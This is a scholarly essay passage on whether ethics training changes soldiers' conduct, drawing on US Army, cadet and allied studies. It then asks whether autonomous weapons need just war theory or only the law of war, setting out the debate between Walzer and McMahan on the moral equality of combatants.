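The best-known attempt to measure the effect of ethics training came out of a series of US Army surveys. The Army added ethics questions to its mental health survey in Iraq in 2006, after cases such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the killing of civilians at Haditha. That year, 11% of 1,320 soldiers said members of their unit "modify" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6% said members "ignore" them. In 2007, the figures were 8% and 5% of 2,195 soldiers.

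These percentages reflect what soldiers reported about other members of their unit, so they don't show what share of soldiers broke the rules. Several people could have been describing one incident, and a soldier who broke the rules unobserved would not be counted. "Modify" is also vague, since it could cover a sergeant's small adjustment for an unusual street or a serious breach. Still, some soldiers evidently regarded the rules as negotiable when they got in the way.

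Training did not always leave troops sure how to act or willing to report misconduct. Thompson and Jetly report that about 80% of the soldiers and marines in the 2006 survey had been trained in the proper treatment of non-combatants, yet about a quarter had faced ethical situations where they were unsure how to respond. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

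In late 2007 the general commanding one division in Iraq ordered a new ethics training programme. His staff, led by the division's psychiatrist, designed a 60- to 90-minute session, which Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) describe in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each leader had a script and film clips to start the discussion. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers searching a village just after a fight. In another, from *Black Hawk Down*, a soldier has to work out whether a child is a combatant. The leaders also covered the Army's values, the basic law of war, warning signs of misconduct and the current rules of engagement, and the designers encouraged them to bring in situations their own unit was facing.

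Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. In the first sample, 397 soldiers answered the Army's 2007 survey three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The training took place seven to eight months into the deployment. Three to four months after the training, 421 of 500 invited soldiers completed a second survey. In the table, "statistically significant" means that a difference is larger than chance variation between samples would normally produce.

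| What soldiers reported | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met ethical situations and didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% | Yes |
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed private property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
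| Unit members "modify" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | No |
| Unit members "ignore" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |
| Would report a unit member for breaking the rules of engagement | 37.3% | 62.0% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |

These are large changes for such a short session, but after the training more than a third of the soldiers still did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The surveys found no reliable effect on the two questions about bending the rules of engagement, which bear most directly on whether ethics teaching makes soldiers keep the rules. However, so few soldiers reported such conduct (13 before the training and 11 after, for the "ignore" question) that the surveys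 could easily have missed a real improvement.

The training may not have caused all the changes. The whole brigade took part, so there was no untrained group to show whether the changes would have happened anyway. The surveys were also anonymous and drew two separate samples, so individual soldiers' answers could not be compared over time. Later accounts sometimes make the design sound stronger than it was. Whetham mentions a comparison with soldiers who did not receive the training, and Thompson and Jetly mention a comparison with "these same soldiers'" earlier answers.

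Warner and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They reply that they would have expected results to worsen without the training, because in the wider 2007 survey soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade. But their combat figures suggest another possible explanation. In the first sample, 50% of soldiers had been attacked or ambushed, compared with 51% in the second, taken more than six months later. If the question covered the whole deployment, as their description implies, the later months may have been much quieter for many soldiers. Some other experiences did become more common, such as seeing dead Americans, which rose from 29% to 37%. The intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study, ahead of post-traumatic stress, so a lull in the fighting could explain part of the drop in misconduct. It is a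 less convincing explanation for the greater willingness to report.

All the results also depend on what soldiers reported about themselves and their comrades. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment, but soldiers whose leaders had just told them what they expected knew which answers their leaders wanted, which could make the training look more effective than it was. However, several questions were about damage or violence "when it was not necessary". Soldiers who had learned to be stricter about what counts as necessary should have reported more misconduct, but they reported less. The training probably did some good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

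### Cadets, leaders and the trade-off over civilians

The mortar team beside the clinic puts the mission, the patrol's safety and the patients' lives at stake. Andrew Bell calls this kind of choice the combatant's trilemma. He put versions of it to 1,126 US Army officer trainees at the beginning or end of their training. Some were at West Point, the Army's four-year academy. Others were in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students part-time at civilian universities, or at Officer Candidate School, a three-month course. All three programmes teach the same norms, but West Point devotes far more hours to them.

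One question was whether trainees would risk the safety of members of their own unit to limit civilian deaths from collateral damage. New trainees in all three programmes were generally ambivalent or put their own troops first. Those finishing ROTC or Officer Candidate School answered much as those starting did. West Point cadets near graduation were significantly more willing to accept the risk, and put civilians ahead of their own unit's safety. The shorter programmes had an effect, though, when the choice was between civilians and a military objective. Persuading future officers to give up a military advantage to protect civilians seems to take less teaching than persuading them to endanger their own soldiers.

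Civilian university students showed no change between the beginning and end of their studies, so growing up and going to university do not explain the West Point result. Selection might explain some of it, because West Point chooses its cadets and they choose a life of full-time military discipline. They started with views like those of other trainees, but they may have been readier to absorb what the academy taught. Bell also compared different people at the start and the end, and cadets who drop out could differ from those who stay. Answering a questionnaire also has no consequences, unlike deciding to send a squad into a building that may hold civilians.

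Bell gathered evidence closer to combat by surveying Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their unit leaders. The veterans remembered West Point graduates enforcing the law of war more than other officers did, but not enforcing general discipline more strictly, which suggests that the graduates were not simply stricter about everything. The graduates also seemed to put more emphasis on values and on protecting civilians, but with the number of veterans surveyed, neither of these differences was statistically significant.

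Bell found a much stronger connection between what leaders said and what units did. Veterans who recalled a leader telling them that protecting civilians was right, or was part of being an American soldier, were far more likely to say that their unit had made it a priority. The connection held after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat, time under fire and several other factors. But the same veteran described both the leader and the unit, often years later, so someone proud of how the unit behaved may well remember the leader as more principled, whatever the leader said.

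Political outlook matters as well. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions. When protecting civilians conflicted with military advantage or the safety of their own troops, cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave it more priority than those who leaned Republican. The gap partly persisted after military training. Bell and colleagues explain it with moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals and conservatives give different weight to values such as care, loyalty and authority. Two lieutenants can learn the same law from the same instructors and still disagree, without either breaking a rule, about how much risk the patrol should take for the patients.

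### Practising under pressure

Cadets are usually rested and safe when they fill in questionnaires. In an experiment published in 2001, Norwegian researchers had 44 officer cadets go without sleep for most of a week and then ordered them to fire on a dimly lit camp. The cadets expected realistic dummies, but the figures were people, who began to move before the order came. Twenty-six cadets pulled the trigger on weapons that the instructors had secretly disabled. Sixteen of the 18 who held back had noticed that the figures were alive, but only one of those sixteen tried to warn the others.

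Thompson and Jetly conclude from research on stress that classroom teaching should continue but is not enough. They want instructors to add ethical problems to the hardest field exercises before a deployment, so that soldiers practise moral decisions while tired and busy with something else. Whetham quotes a similar scheme from the Canadian military psychologist Deanna Messervey, in which soldiers learn the main lessons in calm conditions, then face dilemmas under simulated stress, and finally practise stepping in when someone stages misconduct.

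Canada did this in Exercise Maple Guardian, a three-week rehearsal for troops about to leave for Afghanistan. During a patrol, soldiers might come across a woman being beaten, or hear that members of the Afghan security forces were committing theft or sexual abuse. Controllers checked whether someone responded and whether each level of command passed on the report. If the response fell short, they could repeat the event, add another or stop the exercise to talk to the leaders. A soldier who had been through this would at least know that "respect local culture" was not a reason to ignore abuse.

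The argument for such exercises is plausible, but Thompson and Jetly give no figures on whether the Canadian troops later behaved better. They acknowledge that the method is no panacea and adds work to crowded training schedules. An exercise can include only problems that its designers have thought of, although practice in noticing that something is wrong may carry over to problems they did not foresee.

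### Separating moral theory from the rest

Neither Warner nor Bell tested just war theory by itself. The outline of the Iraq session does not mention the theory, although the session covered law that shares principles with it. Warner and colleagues doubt that the choice of film clips mattered much and credit the leaders' discussions, which made soldiers more aware of ethical issues and of what their leaders expected. A private who stopped breaking doors because his sergeant clearly disapproved may not have learned any moral theory.

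Bell uses "IHL training" (for international humanitarian law) to mean training in law, military ethics and military law together. In his fuller academic article on the cadets, he thought the West Point shift was more likely due to the intensity of the academy's socialisation (the process by which newcomers take on a group's norms) than to the extra hours of legal instruction. Graduates he interviewed mentioned ethics simulations, discussions and meetings with combat veterans. Four years among people who admire restraint might change a cadet's views even if nobody explained the theory behind that restraint.

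A Swiss experiment came closer to testing moral reasoning. Researchers at the Swiss Military Academy gave 46 officers a five-day course and compared them with 86 others. Those on the course worked through six dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups that had to agree on an answer. By the end they analysed new dilemmas significantly better, and the 20 retested six months later were still above their starting level. But the course combined ethical theory with moral psychology and a lot of practice, and the researchers scored written answers rather than conduct.

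To isolate what theory contributes, researchers would need two sets of similar units with the same legal briefings and equally committed leaders. One set would also study the moral reasons behind the rules. They would then compare the units' conduct in exercises, civilian complaints, investigation findings and survey responses. Some of this may be possible with existing records. Bell's newer work adds interviews and data on US Army prosecutions to the surveys, according to a notice on SUpost (2026) for a talk he gave at Stanford in May. Evidence that legal and ethical norms meaningfully shape conduct on the battlefield is limited, according to the same notice.

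## If commanders do not consult just war theory, why would a machine?

Ramos, Deptula and Gersten all explained their decisions about force without mentioning just war theory. If experienced officers can do without it, the designers of an autonomous weapon may reasonably wonder why a machine would need it. Their doubt amounts to an argument from practice:

1. Good commanders decide whether to use force by applying the law of war and rules of engagement to the facts. They don't consult just war theory.
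2. An autonomous weapon stands where a subordinate stands. It gets a mission and a set of limits from a commander and acts within them.
3. A subordinate needs no norms beyond the ones the commander applies.
4. So the law of war and rules of engagement are all the moral content an autonomous weapon needs.

The philosopher Lucas (2013) reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. He questions the value of debating whether machines could imitate human moral thinking, because militaries need machines that work reliably, safely and within international law. If engineers can't meet that standard, he wants them to stop until they can. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes Lucas with approval and predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law better than soldiers do.

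### The case for law and orders alone

Much of the argument's strength comes from disagreement among moral theorists. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group behind the first directive on autonomous weapons, said that people can agree on what the laws of war are because they are written down, whereas many ethical theories compete. A design team that wanted to install just war theory would first have to choose a version. Walzer and McMahan disagree even about whether soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, and no court can settle the question.

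A commander also has to know what subordinates will do. If one weapon above the clinic followed a traditionalist theory and the next a revisionist one, the same three people beside the tube might live or die depending on which weapon was overhead. The revisionist weapon might even hold its fire for the whole war because its own side's cause was unjust. That could be morally right, but few defence ministries would buy a weapon that might do this.

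Rules are also easier to correct than moral theories. If headquarters decides that 200 metres is too wide a margin around a clinic, it can change the number overnight. Philosophers may take decades to find a flaw in a moral theory and may never agree on how to fix it. This advantage is limited, though, because the rules that change quickly are the secret rules of engagement, not the public law of war, so outsiders can't check which ones a weapon is using.

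The United Nations General Assembly has called for "appropriate rules and measures" on autonomous weapons, and Deptula replies that American policy already contains them.

The comparison with a subordinate is the weaker part of the argument. Scharre said in a lecture that an autonomous weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is" (Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, 2019). Heller likewise holds that these weapons don't decide anything, since they only execute targeting rules that people chose beforehand.

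A defender of the argument could drop the comparison with commanders and point out that nobody thinks a rifle needs moral theory either. But a soldier decides when to fire a rifle. A lieutenant who sends a sergeant to watch the clinic relies on the sergeant's good sense as well as on the orders. If a weapon replaces the sergeant, only the people who program and launch it can supply that good sense, and they have to do so beforehand.

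### Theory behind the rules

Commanders may be using just war theory without consulting it, because other people built it into their rules. Cordero (2018), a US Air Force pilot who had flown Predator drones, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the End of Just War* that the theory reaches people in combat indirectly, through the rules of engagement, political leaders' decisions to go to war and the objectives that commanders choose for a campaign. All of these, Cordero writes, "conform to the tenets of Just War Theory".

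"Conform" is too strong, because if every decision to go to war conformed to just war theory, there would be no unjust wars. History supports a weaker claim, since Vitoria's argument about incidental deaths survives in the modern rule of proportionality.

Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, looks for the theory in current American policy. The Pentagon's directive requires anyone who commands or operates these weapons to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Bain reasons that this judgement must have some basis, such as the just war tradition, and notes that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual discusses the tradition. This inference is weak, because an officer could exercise appropriate judgement on the basis of law, experience or religion. The Pentagon's principles for artificial intelligence (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable)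 are not specific to war and would apply almost as well to a bank.

Someone who holds the argument from practice can accept that centuries of moral reasoning shaped the law, because a weapon that follows the law already benefits from that reasoning, much as a calculator gives correct answers without containing any proofs. But a person writing a new rule for the weapon needs moral reasons when the law doesn't settle the question. For example, the law doesn't specify how far from a clinic the weapon must hold fire, so an officer who chooses 200 metres instead of 20 is deciding how much risk the patrol will take to protect the patients.

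### The girl with the goats

Scharre's best-known example comes from early in the war in Afghanistan, when he was with a Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border. The team had moved in at night, and at sunrise the men found they had little cover and that the nearby village knew they were there. A girl of about five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around the men, watching them. They later realised that a chirping they had heard was a radio, and that she was reporting on them. She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and eventually the team had to leave.

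The Rangers talked afterwards about what they would do in a similar situation. They might catch a civilian who came that close and search for a radio, to find out whether the enemy already knew their position or they still had a couple of hours. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed it, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age for combatants. He also thinks it would have been wrong. He says a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

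He may be mistaken about the law. The girl belonged to no armed force, so the legal question is whether she was a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets out three tests, all of which must be met. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, by itself or as part of a coordinated operation. It must be designed to support one side against the other.

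Reporting a sniper team's position to fighters who are about to attack it seems to pass all three tests. The guidance's examples of direct participation include lookouts at an ambush and people who pass tactical intelligence to attacking forces. The girl's age doesn't necessarily protect her, because the last test concerns the purpose of the act, not her state of mind. On this reading, even children too young for lawful recruitment and civilians forced to take part may lose their protection.

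Other parts of the guidance support protecting the girl. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a civilian is protected, and the Rangers apparently worked out what the radio meant only later. While she was circling them, they may have had little more than a suspicion about a child with goats. Her protection would also have returned once she had finished reporting and gone home. The guidance makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their part in an attack, such as a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in his truck. It isn't clear whether this exception covers a five-year-old, who might know that she was talking about the soldiers without understanding what would happen next.

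The most disputed recommendation is that attackers should use no more force than they need, even against a lawful target. The ICRC's example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is sending targeting information by radio. If the opposing force firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to capture this person without extra risk. The Rangers controlled very little, and the guidance doesn't ask troops to take additional risks to capture an enemy alive. Still, the Rangers thought of catching the next person who came that close, which suggests they saw an alternative to shooting.

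None of this guidance is binding, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) report in *Programmed to Obey* that key states and legal commentators largely rejected it. A more permissive view of necessity goes back to an American tribunal that tried German generals after the Second World War. Schmitt, in an essay on military necessity, quotes its ruling that a belligerent may use "any amount and kind of force", within the laws of war, to make the enemy submit with the least loss of time, life and money. Birhane (2021) takes a position between the two, that forces may target children who take a direct part in hostilities, but that there is legal support for applying the tests differently to children than to adults.

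A competent lawyer could therefore have advised the Rangers either way. A programmer would have to build one reading into the machine, and whether the girl lived might depend on that choice.

Scharre's prediction about the machine also depends on an assumption about its instructions. The law of war never requires anyone to attack, so a weapon programmed only with the law would have prohibitions but no reason to act, and someone would have to add an instruction. The weapon would kill the girl if it were instructed to attack every lawful target in the area and the programmer had chosen the permissive reading, but not if it were instructed to watch the border and fire only at people who are shooting. The sample Marine Corps card that Butler reprints includes an instruction that would suit the case better than either, which is to detain civilians who interfere with the mission. But an armed drone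 can't detain anyone, so its designers would have to choose between shooting, calling for help and letting her go.

Better sensors might even have put the girl in more danger. The Rangers' doubt about her was part of what protected her, and there would have been less doubt if a weapon had picked up the radio signal at once.

It is harder to say why nobody suggested shooting. Scharre gives a moral explanation, that the girl didn't know any better and had been pressed into a war she wanted no part of. The Rangers' rules of engagement, which he doesn't describe, may also have forbidden it. Or the men may have seen that killing a child near a village that knew their position would be extremely dangerous. His story doesn't show which of these reasons applied, and he tells it to make a point about machines. But it is good evidence that soldiers don't consider everything the law might allow, because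 the men never weighed shooting her. Software that compares each person in view with a definition of a lawful target would compare the girl too.

### Holding fire when the law permits it

The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky turn this difference into a general objection. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. They worry that the weapons will use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, whereas soldiers use that permission selectively.

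Shany and Shereshevsky take their main illustration from Walzer, who collected stories of soldiers who held their fire. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot at "Fascists", but he saw this man as a fellow creature and didn't feel like shooting at him. The law would have permitted him to fire. Shany and Shereshevsky care less about his pity than about his freedom to choose, for a good reason or for no reason. They argue that with a machine, neither the person who launches it nor the person it attacks can believe that things might still turn out differently.

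They probably overstate how free a soldier is. The law of war lets a soldier spare a lawful target, but he can be punished for refusing a lawful order to fire at a particular man. Nothing in Orwell's account suggests he had such an order. The freedom to choose is also of doubtful value, since a soldier who can spare a lawful target on a whim can also shoot an unlawful one. Heller cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who asks whether bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander might in principle show mercy.

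Heller adds that soldiers have little chance to act on compassion in modern war. A crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet can't see individual people. He also cites figures from Vietnam indicating that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. That shows that most soldiers will fire at some point, but not how often they spare a particular person. Orwell would presumably have counted among the 90%, even though he spared the man holding up his trousers.

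Mercy can also get soldiers on the merciful side killed. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They argued about it and then scared him away instead of killing him. Their sergeant told them they should have shot him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant and points out that nobody could know what the German did afterwards. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) criticises the related idea that combatants have dignity-based moral rights beyond those in the law of war. If Zając is right, a weapon that shows an enemy soldier no mercy doesn't wrong the soldier, though it may still be better to spare him.

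Restraint can also be a written rule. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive ordering leaders to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to die. The law permitted many of those strikes, but McChrystal restricted them because he thought civilian deaths were turning Afghans against the coalition and could lose it the war. A weapon could apply a rule like this more consistently than a frightened platoon. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their objection would be somewhat weaker if engineers built weapons that held back where the law didn't require it, but they see few signs that states plan to build them.

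But McChrystal wrote that he couldn't prescribe the right use of force for every condition on a complex battlefield, and that he expected troops to internalise his intent. A machine's rules would be incomplete too. In the girl's case, a designer could forbid attacks on anyone who looks younger than twelve, and that rule would have saved her. But the Taliban could respond by sending children who look that young, and the rule wouldn't protect a confused old man with the same radio. Designers could keep adding rules as such cases came up. Even if they could eventually cover every case, they would usually discover a gap only after someone had died because of it.

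### Conscience and unlawful orders

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and a programmer could include that duty in a machine's rules. But knowing the rule isn't enough to recognise such an order under pressure, or to find the nerve to refuse a superior. Soldiers who do these things rely on conscience and training, and the studies of American soldiers and cadets suggest that training can help.

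Heller quotes Duncan Purves and two co-authors, who argue that a machine without moral judgement can't resist an immoral order as a human soldier might. Heller replies that programmers could lock in the basic rules so that no commander could override them. The weapon would then not attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, whatever the order. He thinks this would be an improvement, because soldiers seem far more likely to obey illegal orders than to disobey them.

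His evidence for that comparison is weak. He cites a list of 20 places where people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Many of those killings may have happened without an order, and the list can't include killings that were prevented because somebody refused to carry them out. His lock also depends on whoever controls the software. A government that wanted a massacre could have the weapons built without the lock, and it would no longer need thousands of soldiers to cooperate.

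The presence of human soldiers does not guarantee restraint either. HCSS's *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023) recounts what a Russian defector said about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian forces killed large numbers of civilians in 2022. He said his unit had a direct command to kill anyone who shared information about its position, and "if someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them". HCSS also mentions a cynical reading, that the Russian authorities planted the story to explain the killings. If the defector's account is true, these soldiers had permission to kill people for roughly what the girl did, on much less evidence.

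Conscience can also lead a soldier to break a good rule. In Afghanistan in 2008 a Canadian captain, Robert Semrau, shot a gravely wounded Taliban fighter, apparently out of mercy. The law forbids killing a wounded man who is out of the fight, whatever the motive. A court martial acquitted Semrau of murder but convicted him of disgraceful conduct, and he lost his commission. Loyalty may have a similar effect. American soldiers in Iraq said that comrades had "modified" the rules of engagement, and some of those comrades may have believed they owed it to their friends.

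The evidence doesn't show whether conscience prevents more wrongful killing than it causes, and scholars still disagree. Schwarz and Renic (2025) criticised Heller's article in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium run by the journal that had published his article. Heller (2025) replied in the same symposium with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

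### Three jobs for a theory

Asking whether a machine should "consult" just war theory conflates three possible uses of the theory. Software inside the machine could use it as a set of premises for working out whether to attack. The people who write the machine's rules could use it as a guide. Or people could use it as a standard for judging what the machine does.

The argument from practice is most convincing against running just war theory inside the machine. Software above the clinic would reason from contested premises in seconds, and its commander would have trouble predicting the result. Bain describes a more ambitious design, in which a weapon develops its own ethical framework from a few core principles. He says no weapon can do this yet, and that nothing guarantees its framework would match the ones people already use.

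Commanders' habits are much weaker evidence about the people who write the rules, who have to choose between readings of the law on child lookouts and decide what the weapon does when it can't detain anyone. Heller holds that when an autonomous weapon kills, the decision belongs to the humans who determined what it would target. Cordero similarly concludes that the principles of jus in bello apply to the weapon's users, not to the weapon. If they are right, some of the moral thinking that a soldier now does on a mountaintop has to happen in an office months earlier. The people in the office won't have seen the girl, but they have time to argue, so theory may be more useful there.

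A standard for judging results requires no moral reasoning from the machine. Testers could put a simulated child with a radio in front of a weapon and record whether it fires. If it does, a lawyer who accepts the permissive reading would pass it, and anyone who wanted to fail it anyway would need a standard from outside the law. Scharre uses one when he calls the shot legal but wrong. The law of war contains no judgment about who ought to win, so Heller also uses an outside standard when he says it would be good if soldiers' mercy made an aggressor lose the war.

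Such a standard does not have to be a complete theory. Traditionalists and revisionists would probably both condemn shooting the girl, so testers could fail the weapon without first deciding whether combatants are moral equals. The standard would help them less if the simulated figure were a sixteen-year-old conscript carrying mortar rounds.

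## Where moral theory and the law disagree, which should a weapon follow?

A conscript carrying mortar rounds is a lawful target whichever army he belongs to. Michael Walzer thinks attacking him is also morally permissible. Jeff McMahan thinks that depends on whether the conscript's side is in the wrong, but he doesn't want the law to make this distinction. If McMahan is right, a weapon's designers have to choose between the correct moral theory and the rules that work best in war.

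### The soldier and the bank robber

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) repeatedly finds soldiers writing in letters and memoirs that enemy soldiers are as blameless as they are, even if the enemy's country is fighting a criminal war. They see them as "poor sods, just like me" who didn't make the war. Walzer concludes that soldiers on both sides have the same licence to kill each other, but not to kill the wounded or men trying to surrender. This licence rests on mutual consent if the soldiers fight freely, and on shared servitude if their states make them fight, in which case the war "is not their crime".

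Traditional theorists usually add that people who threaten others lose their right not to be attacked. Soldiers threaten each other, so each side may attack the other. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, answers with a case that Walzer himself uses. A thief robbing a bank shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun. The guard was a threat to the thief, but the thief is still a murderer. He had no right to rob the bank, so he had no right to defend himself against the people protecting it. McMahan says the same of a soldier who invades another country. The defenders shooting at him have done nothing wrong, so they keep their right not to be killed, and he has no right to kill them even though he is in danger.

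Walzer distinguishes the soldier from the thief because nobody made the thief rob the bank, whereas states deceive and coerce young men and tell them that fighting is their duty. McMahan replies that these facts are at best excuses. A soldier with a good excuse may deserve no blame or punishment, but he has still killed someone he had no right to kill.

McMahan also argues that an unjust war can rarely satisfy proportionality. An attack that kills civilians has to achieve some good that outweighs their deaths, and bringing an unjust cause closer to victory doesn't count as such a good. A surprise attack on an army asleep in its barracks is another problem for the traditional theory. If that army has no plans for war, its soldiers threaten nobody, so the theory's reason for treating soldiers as targets doesn't apply.

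McMahan argues instead that a person becomes liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. Attacking someone who is liable doesn't violate their rights. In his science-fiction example, a villain drugs a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that compels her to hunt you down and kill you. The villain then has an accident and ends up on a respirator, unable to call her off. You can survive only by shooting her or by taking the respirator's battery to start a car. McMahan thinks you should take the battery because the villain, not the woman, is responsible for the threat, even though only she now poses it.

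### A conscript, a volunteer and a scientist

Suppose country A invades country B to seize a province. One of A's soldiers is a conscript who guards a fuel depot because officers threatened his family. Another is a volunteer who supports the invasion and joined a well-paid elite unit to take part in it. One of A's scientists designs guidance systems for the missiles that A is firing at B's army. She works in a weapons plant and lives in a suburb.

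| | Traditional theory | McMahan's theory | Law of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's conscript | B's forces may kill him | B's forces may kill him, but perhaps only after taking extra risks to spare him | Lawful target |
| A's volunteer | B's forces may kill him | B's forces may use as much force as they need to remove the threat | Lawful target |
| A's scientist | Perhaps a target at the plant, never at home | Liable in principle even at home, perhaps more than either soldier | Civilian, though the plant is a military objective |
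| B's soldier defending the province | A's forces may kill him | A's forces may not kill him | Lawful target |

McMahan's model for the two soldiers is the 1991 war over Kuwait. He thinks coalition forces were entitled to do whatever was necessary against the Republican Guard, an elite volunteer force loyal to the regime. But they may have been obliged to accept more danger to themselves to kill fewer of the conscripts whom the regime had forced into the desert. Walzer has replied that such distinctions would be useless on a real battlefield, where guardsmen and conscripts may be fighting side by side.

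The 1954 coup in Guatemala is the case in McMahan's article closest to the scientist's. Executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the American government to organise the coup, and the new regime returned land to the company that the old one had nationalised. McMahan holds that the executives were at least as responsible as the soldiers, and that killing them would have been permissible if it had been as effective in preventing the coup as killing the soldiers. The scientist didn't start A's war, but McMahan's criterion also covers people who sustain an unjust threat.

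McMahan adds so many conditions that B's forces would hardly ever be justified in killing her. The traditional proportionality test compares the threat a target poses with the harm of removing that threat. McMahan also considers the target's degree of responsibility, which is very low for most civilians. Killing one civilian seldom does much to stop a war, and attackers rarely know who is responsible or can reach that person without hitting neighbours. He therefore wants soldiers to presume that civilians are innocent.

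Critics of moral equality disagree about the conscript. McMahan holds him responsible to some degree, because he is still a moral agent who chose to obey. Barry and Christie take a middle position in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*. They argue that soldiers on opposite sides are sometimes moral equals, and that a blameless soldier isn't liable to be killed even if his side's cause is unjust. On this view, B's army would need some other justification for killing a blameless conscript, such as the necessity of stopping the invasion.

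In a 2011 talk recorded by the University of Oxford, the philosopher Seth Lazar turned this uncertainty into a dilemma for revisionists. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, a great many civilians are liable too. If liability requires more than that, many soldiers aren't liable, and an army can't tell which ones. Revisionists often reply that such problems count against writing their view into law, not against its truth. *The Morality and Law of War* points out that most of them still reach quite conventional practical conclusions, including immunity for civilians.

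### Why McMahan would keep the law as it is

McMahan calls his principles the "deep morality" of war and treats the laws of war as conventions for limiting its savagery. He thinks the law must, for now, give both sides the same rules. His main reason, in *Laws of War*, is that soldiers can seldom establish whether their war is just, and most on either side believe it is. Both sides would therefore do whatever the law permitted only to the just side. If B's forces could lawfully kill weapons scientists at home, A's forces would claim the same right and probably use it more often.

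Punishing soldiers merely for fighting in an unjust war would make matters worse. No court could give a whole army fair trials, and the winner would declare its own war just. Soldiers who expected a trial would also have a reason not to surrender. Each side has reason to follow a convention only while the other does, so one side's breach can end a limit that protects everyone.

McMahan regards having the same rules for both sides as a temporary measure. He wants an impartial international court to rule on whether wars are just, preferably while they are being fought. Soldiers could then find out whether their side's war had been ruled just, and the law could begin to treat the two sides differently.

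The philosopher Henry Shue rejects the idea that the law falls short of a deeper standard. He argues that soldiers in war cannot sort the people in front of them by moral liability, so a principle that requires sorting cannot be a standard for war. He concludes that the morality of war is the best set of rules for those conditions. McMahan answers that war differs from other violence only in scale and complexity. If war had a separate morality, he argues, nobody could tell whether a killing was murder without first knowing whether a war was under way.

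Waldron (2018), in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, is more worried that philosophers who call these laws mere conventions could weaken them without supplying anything better. The laws are not robust, and people have to apply them amid fear, confusion and violence.

Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, tries to bring law and morality closer together. He reads the law of war as a set of prohibitions, so A's soldier breaks no law of war when he kills one of B's defenders, but the law doesn't give him a right to do it. Haque also holds that soldiers should follow the law because they will do what morality requires more often that way than by judging each person for themselves. This argument works well for the scientist in the suburb but less well for B's defenders, because A's soldiers can obey every rule and still kill them wrongly.

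### When the soldier is a machine

McMahan's reasons concern what people know, believe and fear, so some of them don't apply to a machine. A weapon doesn't fear a trial, so it wouldn't keep fighting to avoid one, though its commander might.

Software applies a rule without believing anything about it, so another difficulty with human soldiers doesn't arise. Walzer argues that people won't accept a limit in war just because it is useful, since it must also match their sense of right and wrong. McMahan wonders whether armies would then have to teach soldiers that the conventions are the deep morality of war, and admits that he doesn't know what to say about this.

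Ignorance about the cause remains, and may do more damage. A weapon could process far more documents than a soldier could, but its owner would choose the documents or enter the answer directly, and both A and B would enter "just". A soldier can read a foreign newspaper and refuse to go. McMahan, in *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argues that soldiers who can't be sure about their cause should lean towards refusal. He also expects refusals to hamper unjust wars much more than just ones, because people seldom mistake a just war for an unjust one. A government with an army of machines would face this check only from the people who maintain and launch them.

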